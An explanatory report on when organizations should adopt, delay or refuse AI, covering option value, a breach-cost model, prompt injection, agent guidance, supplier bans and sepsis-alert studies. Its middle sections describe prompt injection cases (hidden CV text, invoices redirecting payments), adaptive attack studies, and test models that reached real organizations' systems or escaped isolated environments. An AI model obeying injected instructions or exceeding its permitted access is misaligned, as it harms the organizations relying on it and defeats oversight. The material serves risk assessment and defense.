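Waiting can be better than either adopting or refusing AI, provided that the organization learns something in the meantime. Economists worked out the value of waiting in two separate fields. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. In a 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck studied firms deciding whether to build a factory before they know the future price of its product. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two approaches are equivalent.

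Suppose an AI system is equally likely to gain an organization 100 or lose it 60. Adopting it now is worth half of 100 minus half of 60, or 20, so a manager who has to decide today should adopt it. But suppose the organization could find out which outcome to expect by waiting a year. It would then adopt the system only if it expected the gain, so waiting is worth half of 100, or 50, minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore the better decision if the delay costs less than 30.

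The threshold of 30 is the option value. In Fisher's formula, it is the average result of choosing after learning the facts (here 50) minus the best average result of choosing beforehand (here 20). It can't be negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a manager who cares only about average results should wait if D is small enough. D includes the gains the organization misses by waiting and any harm the existing process does in the meantime, which could be large in some hospitals.

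Waiting is never the better choice if the organization learns nothing from it. At the end of the year it faces the same even chances, so waiting is worth 20 − D, which is less than 20 whenever delay costs anything. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in guidance on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that no further information can resolve. A hospital that defers should therefore be able to name the information it is waiting for, such as a neighboring hospital's results or an independent security test, rather than just waiting for the technology to mature.

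The case for refusing AI is weaker when an organization can withdraw it with little loss. Suppose that the organization can withdraw a bad system after losing only 10 instead of 60. Adopting now is then worth half of 100 minus half of 10, or 45, up from 20. Waiting is still worth 50 − D, so it is better only if D is below 5. Keeping the analog fallback in working order is therefore worth up to 25 to the organization. Similarly, Pindyck's work on factories finds that a firm facing moderate uncertainty should build much less capacity when it can't reverse the investment than when it can.

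But the loss is only 10 if somebody notices the system is bad and the organization acts in time. If it catches only half of its bad systems early and loses the full 60 on the others, its average loss from a bad system is 35. Adopting now is then worth 32.5, and waiting is better if D is below 17.5. Arkansas took three years to stop using an algorithm that was cutting people's care, so an organization should be skeptical of its own claim that it could stop quickly. Stopping also can't reverse some losses, such as a leak of patient records from a hospital's AI tool.

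The example also assumes that the facts arrive whether or not the organization uses the system. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's original result relies on it. Often an organization can learn how an AI system behaves in its own work only by using it, so a limited trial may be better than waiting. If the organization tries the system on a tenth of its work, it loses 6 if the system is bad and still gains most of the 100 if it is good, so the trial is worth up to 47, minus what the organization loses by delaying the other nine tenths. An organization learns much less about attacks from a trial, though, because an attacker has little reason to target a small pilot and may wait until the system controls something valuable.

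Option value is a reason to avoid final refusals as well as hasty adoption. Suppose the chance of a good system is one in four and adopting now has an expected value of −20. A manager deciding once and for all would refuse and get nothing. A manager who waits and adopts only a good system can expect 25, minus the cost of monitoring. It therefore makes sense to set a review date for most refusals, unless no new information could remove the danger.

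Withdrawing an AI system can be hard to reverse. Once an organization has canceled the contract and reassigned the staff who ran the system, starting again costs money. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, apply one method to both starting and scrapping a project, and find that for reasonable assumptions a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. By the same reasoning, an organization should not scrap a useful system over one bad month if more evidence is coming. This argument is weak when the system may be injuring people, because more people could be hurt while the organization waits. The organization can also suspend the system while it investigates, which keeps open the option of bringing it back.

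Option value is easy to overstate, because any delay looks prudent. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than accurate estimates of ordinary costs and benefits. The chapter also gives climate change as an example of how delay can itself do irreversible harm. An organization considering AI will usually learn more by measuring how well its present process works than by refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

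### Why better AI can justify using less of it

The examples so far treat a system's risk as fixed, but an organization decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it, and each decision affects the other. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models the two decisions together and finds that when a breach would be very costly, a firm may be right to use AI less after the AI improves. Choi calls this the "deployment paradox."

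The model has five quantities:

- α (alpha) is how widely the firm uses AI
- d is what it spends on protecting that use
- θ (theta) is how capable the AI is
- λ (lambda) is how much damage a breach does, given how well the firm can contain one
- μ (mu) is how ready the firm is to benefit, for example because it has redesigned its work

The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

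The first term is the benefit, which grows with the AI's capability and the firm's readiness. The second term, α²/2, is the cost of fitting AI into the organization, which rises faster as use spreads. If those were the only terms, the firm would choose α = θ + μ. The third term is the expected loss from a breach. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with use and falls with protection. The damage, λαθ, grows with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems more data and more power to act. The last term is security spending.

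To find the best level of protection, hold α fixed and ask what one more unit of spending saves. Differentiating the expected loss with respect to d shows that it saves λθα²/(α + d)². The firm should keep spending until the saving falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives α + d = α√(λθ), so

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This applies when λθ is greater than 1. Otherwise, even the first unit of protection saves no more than it costs, so the firm spends nothing.

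At the best level of spending, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ), whatever the value of α, because the firm increases its protection in step with its use. The expected loss comes to α√(λθ). Adding the security spending brings the full security burden to 2α√(λθ) − α, and putting that into the profit formula leaves

[θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

This is largest when α equals the expression in square brackets, so the best level of use is

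α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When λθ is 1 or less, the same steps give α = μ + θ(1 − λ), and the two formulas agree when λθ = 1.

This table applies the formula to a firm with μ = 1.5 and λ = 2. The last column is the firm's profit when it makes the best choices, which equals α²/2.

| Capability θ | Best use if there were no risk | Best use α | Security spending d | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
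| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1/4 | 3.125 |

(A breach chance of 1 in the top row doesn't mean that attackers are certain to break into the firm. It means that the firm leaves the added risk from AI undefended because protecting it would cost more than it saved.)

The best level of use falls by half as capability, θ, rises from 0.5 to 2, then climbs back to 1 and beyond as capability increases further. One more unit of capability adds 1 to the benefit of each unit of use but √(λ/θ) to the security burden, and √(λ/θ) is more than 1 when θ is below λ. The turning point therefore comes where θ equals λ, which is 2 here. Greater readiness, μ, raises the best level of use at every level of capability but doesn't move the turning point.

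According to the profit column, a firm whose system has a capability of 0.5 would lose by upgrading to 2, break even at 4.5 and gain at 8. So a firm may be right to keep its old system even when the new one is past the turning point, because profit has not yet recovered to its earlier level. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap."

Better containment raises the level of AI use that is best for the firm. If limiting what the AI can reach and separating its networks cuts λ from 2 to 0.5, the best level of use at a capability of 2 rises from 0.5 to 2.5. With λ still at 2, the firm would need an AI four times as capable to reach that level. Choi distinguishes this kind of investment from security spending, d, which makes a breach less likely but doesn't limit the damage. Cutting λ resembles what Kletz recommended for chemicals, since a breach can't expose data that the system never held.

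Refusal appears in the model when λ is large. With μ = 1.5 and λ = 4, the formula gives zero or less for every capability θ between about 0.6 and 10.4, so the firm should not use AI in that range at all. Choi describes a firm in this position, with λ above μ + 1, as shutting down its AI altogether, but under the formula a system with a capability of 0.25 is still worth using at a level of 0.75, and one with a capability of 16 at a level of 2.5. Such a firm might sensibly run a simple tool with little access, refuse a more powerful one, and reconsider when something much better comes along.

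### What the model gives for hospitals, banks and shops

Choi illustrates the model with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach. The global average, $4.88 million, corresponds to λ = 1, and each sector's λ is its average cost divided by that figure. Every sector has μ = 2 and, without any risk, would use AI at a level of 4 when θ = 2.

| Sector | Breach cost, 2024 | λ | Best use at θ = 2 | Upgrade from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2? | Best use counting harm to outsiders |
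|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.62 | Yes | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.98 | Yes | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.84 | No | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.00 | No | 0 |

The last column shows the level of AI use a regulator would choose if it could limit AI use but not control what firms spend on protection. It includes the harm a breach does to customers, patients and business partners, which the firm doesn't fully pay for. Choi assumes that this outside harm equals 30% of the firm's own loss in retail and 150% in healthcare, with the other two sectors in between. For healthcare, the regulator would choose zero. A hospital that counts only its own costs can therefore use too much AI even if its calculations are correct.

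These figures illustrate the model, and Choi doesn't offer them as estimates of how much AI any sector should use. They are also sensitive to breach costs. With Choi's settings, the decision on whether to upgrade changes at a λ of about 1.2, so a change of around 5% in relative breach costs would reverse it for industrial firms or for banks. In IBM's 2026 figures, summarized by Northdoor (2026), the average breach costs $6.64 million in healthcare and $4.99 million worldwide. That lowers healthcare's λ from 2.00 to about 1.33 and raises its best level of AI use from 1.00 to 1.74. Upgrading would still be the wrong choice in the model, but by a much smaller margin.

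Hospitals have not necessarily become safer places for AI over those two years. IBM measures the financial cost of breaches to organizations and does not count patients who get the wrong treatment. Its average over all kinds of breach is also a poor guide to the damage an AI system with broad access could do. A hospital that wants to use the model should estimate its own λ from what the proposed system could access, and add the injuries that a breach or malfunction could cause.

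### How far to trust the model

The paradox depends on authority exposure rising with capability. If a firm gives a better AI no more access than the old one had, exposure stays fixed at 1 in Choi's model, and the best level of use rises one for one with capability. For the firm with μ = 1.5 and λ = 2, it would rise from about 1.7 at θ = 2 to 7.7 at θ = 8. Choi limits the paradox to firms whose controls have not kept up with their AI. Such a firm could upgrade the AI and keep its permissions unchanged, which is often easier than refusing the upgrade.

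It is uncertain how many firms are in that position. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. According to Claims Journal (2026), IBM's 2026 report found that 92% of organizations that suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to AI. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organizations that avoided a breach also lacked such controls. Perrow makes the same criticism of accident inquiries, which blame conditions at the damaged plant without examining plants where the same conditions did no harm. Neither the Alliance's survey nor IBM's report shows that firms give more access to more capable systems, and Choi says no existing dataset records this.

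The basic model also assumes AI has no value in defense, although companies use it to spot intruders and check for weaknesses. Breaches cost almost $2 million less on average at companies that used AI and automation in their security work, according to IBM (2026). IBM sells such tools, and the companies that buy them may have had better security to begin with, so the true effect is probably smaller. If AI does help a firm contain breaches, a more capable system would lower λ as it raised θ, and the paradox would shrink. But this is a reason to accept a particular system only if that system does the defending, so a hospital can use AI to watch its network and still decline the alert tool.

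Because of other simplifications, the model may understate the case for holding back. The attackers in the model never respond to what the firm does. Choi notes that the range in which firms should hold back could widen if more capable AI drew more attackers. It would also widen if each new connection were harder to defend than the last, or if firms disliked uncertainty as well as expected loss. The model also leaves out competition. A firm may adopt an upgrade because its rivals have, even if it would be right to reject the upgrade when considered alone.

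The same value of α can describe different deployments. A value of 0.5 could mean that a hospital runs a powerful system on a few wards, or that it runs systems with little access on all of them. The risks are quite different, and the formula doesn't show which is better. Choi sketches an extension in which firms move AI from work that needs broad authority to work that doesn't. Where a manager can do that, it is generally a better response to a high λ than cutting all uses by the same proportion.

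Nobody has yet tested the model against what firms do. Choi proposes measuring how firms' use of AI changes as capability improves, and comparing firms that face large breach losses with firms that face small ones. If firms with large losses and weak controls simply used more AI with every improvement, the paradox would not describe them. The official adoption statistics can't settle this, because they count firms that use any AI and don't record how much authority the AI has. Even a clear result would only show how firms behave, and they might keep expanding their use of AI either because the model is wrong or because they have underestimated what a breach would cost.

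## Which security risks can rule AI out?

In Choi's model, a firm can always make a breach less likely by spending more on protection. That is roughly true of most attacks on computers, which is why banks can run software that criminals target. It is less true of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Engineers have made these attacks much harder, but nobody has found a way to prevent them all. An organization therefore has to ask what damage a successful attacker could do with the system. If it couldn't accept that damage and can't remove the system's power to cause it, it should refuse the system, however well the system normally performs.

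### Instructions and data in a language model

Prompt injection resembles *SQL injection*, an older attack on websites, and the resemblance has misled some security staff. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type a command instead of a name and read or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterized queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command.

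A language model has no such separation. It continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the developer's instructions and the outside document are parts of the same text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against the job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

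Developers can mark outside text as data, filter out suspicious phrases, or train a model to give their own instructions priority. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still processes everything as one text. Filters are especially weak because an attacker can keep rephrasing the same instruction. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." In the ordinary confused-deputy problem, someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them, and programmers can usually fix the program. David C doubts that anyone can fix a language model in the same way, and advises developers to reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it could do. David C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

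That advice applies only to language models. An alert tool that applies a fixed formula to pulse and temperature can be wrong, and someone could feed it false readings, but nobody can give it new instructions by writing a sentence in a patient's letter.

### An assistant that reads email and makes payments

Suppose a small company gives an AI assistant access to its inbox and bank account so the assistant can pay suppliers' invoices as they arrive. A stranger emails an invoice with hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. According to David C, the worst case for a model that can use tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Here, anyone who knows the company's email address might be able to spend its money. The company would not give strangers its banking password, so it should refuse this assistant.

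If the company removes the assistant's ability to make payments, the assistant can still sort the invoices and prepare a list for the bookkeeper. A hidden instruction could put a false entry on that list, but criminals already send bookkeepers fake invoices, so the company can keep using its existing checks. The company should also stop the assistant from sending email or opening web links by itself, because an attacker could otherwise make it forward private messages.

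The company could instead let the assistant keep making payments but remove its access to outside email. The assistant might then reimburse travel expenses based on records that only employees can enter. Strangers would have no direct way to put text in front of the model, but a dishonest employee would, so the company would still want a spending limit. Both changes follow a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's.

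Ordinary software can sometimes make the original combination acceptable. Suppose the bank only accepts payments up to a fixed sum, to suppliers on a list that staff maintain. The software enforces these limits whatever the model produces, so the worst an attacker can do is get a real supplier paid early or twice. David C recommends this kind of protection over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Asking a person to approve every payment also helps, but someone who approves 50 a day may soon stop reading the requests.

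Attackers also have routes other than email. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company gives an AI agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Staff are slow to notice because the agent is a trusted user and the logs look normal. A company that removes outside email from its assistant still needs to check which other programs feed the assistant text and who controls them.

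### How much defenses had improved by late 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack. VentureBeat reports that when the AI company Anthropic tested its own agents that operate a web browser, attacks without extra safeguards in place succeeded 50.7% of the time against the model Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% of the time against the later Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. According to The Decoder, attacks on the next model, Opus 5, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

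Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind suspected that such results partly reflected weak attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they tested whether a model would take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66 scenarios, the most of any model tested. Three Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted them in one scenario each.

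Within the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models but only 87% of attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself. A model that looks secure this year may therefore look less secure once attackers have better AI, even if the model hasn't changed.

This was a harsh test because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defenses Google runs outside the model, and the attacker received a score after each attempt. Someone emailing a company usually doesn't get that feedback, although an attacker can practice on a copy of a public model first. In a smaller experiment with Google's other defenses on, the researchers' method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model, with 25 attempts per scenario.

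*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses, including a filter called PIGuard that blocked every attack written in advance. When the attacker could adjust its wording, 28% of attacks got through PIGuard. Some defenses still worked against these adjusted attacks, especially those that apply security rules to the whole system rather than relying on the model to spot an attack. *INFUSE* (2026) compared 19 models over 41,824 attack runs and found that more capable models were not necessarily more resistant.

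Even a low success rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can accept that risk if its AI agent sorts newsletters, but a gas company shouldn't if the agent reading its email can also open a valve. The improvements do justify reconsidering uses with moderate stakes, including some that an organization sensibly refused in 2024.

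### AI near pumps, generators and safety systems

Attacks are only one of the risks of using AI in operational technology. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Britain, Germany and Australia. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies accept that AI can help infrastructure operators, for example by predicting when a machine will need maintenance.

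The agencies list several ways in which AI could make a plant less safe without any attacker:

- The model may *drift*, or become less accurate, as conditions move away from those in its training data. A water works that starts drawing from a different river could cause this.
- AI usually makes the whole system more complex, so faults are harder to trace.
- False alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns.
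- Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and may miss a danger that the AI misses.

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when a system is fairly accurate. Suppose an AI system checks 200 pumps every day, and 20 faults develop in a year. If it catches 18 of them and gives a false alarm on 1% of its other checks, staff receive about 730 false alarms. About one alarm in 42 is real, and operators may reasonably start to ignore the alarms. The agencies ask operators to understand how often false alarms occur compared with real ones.

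The agencies say that before adopting AI, an operator should check whether AI is the most appropriate technology for the job and whether the operator's existing technology would do. The operator should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety, and ask whether it has the staff to maintain an AI system. A plant that can protect a boiler with an ordinary pressure alarm would have little reason to buy an AI system to do it.

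The agencies illustrate this test with an imaginary operator that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires that false alarms be rare. But an operator who copied this example could approve an AI system without doing what the agencies ask. The only risk it includes is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a generator that fails after the AI has rated it healthy could do much more harm. It also includes no comparison with a simpler method, such as a vibration sensor with a fixed limit.

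The agencies are firmest about decisions involving physical danger. They say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Under that advice, an AI system could recommend a date for servicing a generator but should not decide whether to shut down a boiler whose pressure is rising. The advice is harder to apply when a language model summarizes alarms for the person who makes the decision. That person is still formally in charge but is less likely to act on an important alarm if the summary leaves it out.

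An operator that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and should set a level of performance at which the plant switches back. CISA and its partners also recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the network that controls the machinery. The AI can then analyze the pumps' readings, but someone who takes it over can't use it to reach the pumps. If an operator can't arrange a way to return to working without AI, it has good reason to refuse the system, even if the system would be useful.

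### AI agents with broad powers

An AI *agent* can plan and take actions without a person directing each step. Six agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. They advise organizations to use agents based on language models only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice rules out agents for many proposed uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also point out that an organization may run less risk by cutting back or dropping a low-value process than by giving it to an agent.

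The agencies give examples of how an agent can do harm while following its instructions. A company might let an agent install security updates and give it permission to change files on every computer. A dishonest employee then asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs," and it deletes the records that would help the company trace an attack. An agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart.

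According to the NCSC's summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is "not ready for deployment" unless the organization can follow what it does, watch it and limit the harm. A manager can apply this test without estimating the probability of an attack. The test is hard to pass because agents can act faster than people can review their work, and their logs can be too long for anyone to find what matters.

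The agencies don't define "low-risk" precisely, though, and they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defense. They tell organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, but they set no date or measure for when that will be. An organization that follows this advice is in effect putting off the decision, so it should choose its own conditions for revisiting it.

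### When models under test reached real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a test environment run with an outside company. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

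Anthropic had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent AI evaluation group, to investigate the incidents.

A hospital can't use these cases to estimate how likely its own assistant is to attack someone, because the models were being tested on their ability to break into computers and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. But any organization could make the same setup mistake. The instructions described a closed environment, but the network was open, and the network determined what the models could reach. A hospital that tells an agent not to touch the pharmacy system but leaves the connection in place depends on the agent to follow the instruction.

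An organization may also fail to notice such an event afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 records of model activity, missed the fourth case. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million records and found no others. Few organizations could search on that scale, so most would do better to limit an agent's access beforehand than to rely on finding a problem later.

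After the first disclosures, the NCSC published interim advice on August 20, summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organizations to first ask how much independence an agent needs. For higher-risk uses, it recommends blocking network connections by default, allowing only those the task requires, and being able to stop the agent at once. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, and adds that an agent may find weaknesses in the barriers around it.

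People can still catch what the barriers miss. The UK's AI Security Institute had an incident of its own while testing a Claude model. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the institute found in its report that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. A plan to supervise an agent should therefore cover the hours when nobody is at work. If nobody can watch the agent at night, the organization can switch it off then.

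### Refusing a particular supplier

Sometimes an organization accepts the use but objects to the company or country behind the model. In a joint report published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warn that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the trend with the spread of telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it. The chairs write that removing technology of this kind once it is embedded "takes years" and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. Their warning gives businesses a reason to refuse such models early, since withdrawing them later may be slow.

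The companies in the report describe a more manageable problem. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash told investigators that it would need about six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of the others. A company can often replace a model with new software, whereas a telephone carrier has to send people to remove equipment from its sites.

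The slower timetable might still apply to the economy as a whole, because many organizations don't know which models they use. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so their invoices would not show the models. Organizations may also get a model inside something else they buy. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection, and they advise operators to negotiate the right to switch AI features off. Without that right, an operator with a policy against AI could still end up with it in new equipment.

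One concern about Chinese models is that data may reach China, though the committees accept that running a model on servers in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces that risk. They also argue that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests don't reveal, which is harder to rule out and matters more when the model controls something important.

Choosing an American supplier does not solve the problem of prompt injection. The Chinese models did very badly in the Google DeepMind test, but so did Google's own Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also resisted the attack in only one of 100 scenarios. Organizations worried about prompt injection should therefore test the model they plan to use. An organization that refuses one supplier can still use AI from another, although the chairs concede that no American developer yet offers the same combination of price, performance and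 flexibility.

### Bans on particular tools

Some well-known bans on AI tools have been short, or open to review from the start. Samsung stopped staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in 2023, after engineers pasted its source code into ChatGPT. It called the ban temporary while it prepared a secure way to use such tools, and introduced its own model later that year. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in March 2024 because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, the House announced that it would give Copilot to thousands of staff.

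Governments have also restricted AI tools for the general public. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

These few famous cases can't show how often organizations lift bans, but in each the main objection was to what would happen to data that people entered. A supplier can deal with that through a separate version, a new contract or different settings, so an organization that bans a tool for this reason can state which change would end the ban. Suppliers can't yet offer such a change for language models that read strangers' messages and also control money or machinery, because none can promise that prompt injection will fail. A ban on that use should last until the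 organization can remove one of the two abilities or limit them in ways that don't depend on the model.

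## Does AI do better than the process it would replace?

Even if no attacker could misuse an AI tool, it might do its job worse than staff working without it. Hospitals have measured this better than most organizations because they can record what happens to each patient. Their existing processes leave plenty of room for improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Some AI tools have reduced such errors, while others have mostly given nurses more alarms to answer.

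### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

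Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those alerts were right. The model correctly flagged 843 sepsis patients, but doctors gave all but 183 of them timely antibiotics without its help. It therefore flagged 38 stays for each sepsis patient it found whom doctors had not treated in time.

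Epic had reported much better results, with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. AUC, the usual measure of such a model, is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The model could therefore score well by recognizing cases that doctors had already spotted. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers also say they think some of the model's data may have reflected what doctors already suspected.

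The 2021 study covers one health system and can't show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients overall. But it is strong evidence that hospitals adopted the model without knowing what it added to their staff's work. A hospital that had first tested the model on its own records could reasonably have refused it.

### Switching the alerts off in April 2020

Michigan's own hospital turned the model off in April 2020, after its clinical AI committee decided to stop using it. Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as *dataset shift*, the kind of change in conditions that makes a model drift.

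Nurses had noticed the problem first. They complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Three weeks after the first Covid cases, the 24 hospitals in the study had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before, but 43% more sepsis alerts a day. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

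Those counts don't show that the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been useful, because hospitals had canceled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with Covid. Neither paper reports whether staff caught more or fewer cases of sepsis while the alerts were off.

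The hospital nonetheless handled the withdrawal well. Nurses could report a problem to people with the power to fix it, who acted within weeks, whereas Arkansas took three years to drop its home-care algorithm. The withdrawal was temporary. By the time Michigan moved to a new version of the model in late 2024, it was again using the original for alerts.

### A better model that still raises many alarms

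Epic released that second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the original at every site. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

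False alarms were still a problem, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The hospitals also needed very different alert thresholds. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

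The study may overstate the model's performance because it counted sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered tests and antibiotics. This excludes untreated cases, and an alert could itself prompt the orders that made it look correct. The researchers think this effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of alerts influencing doctors by using data from three hospitals near Boston that ran the new version without showing its scores to doctors or nurses. They analyzed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Counting each patient once, by their highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one. Judging each prediction at the time the model made it gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms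 for each true one. The second count is closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse deals with alerts one at a time, without knowing which patients will turn out to be ill.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. A patient who will develop sepsis often sets off an early alert, and muting then hides the later alerts that come when treatment is most urgent. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so muting may do less harm elsewhere, but a hospital should test it before relying on it.

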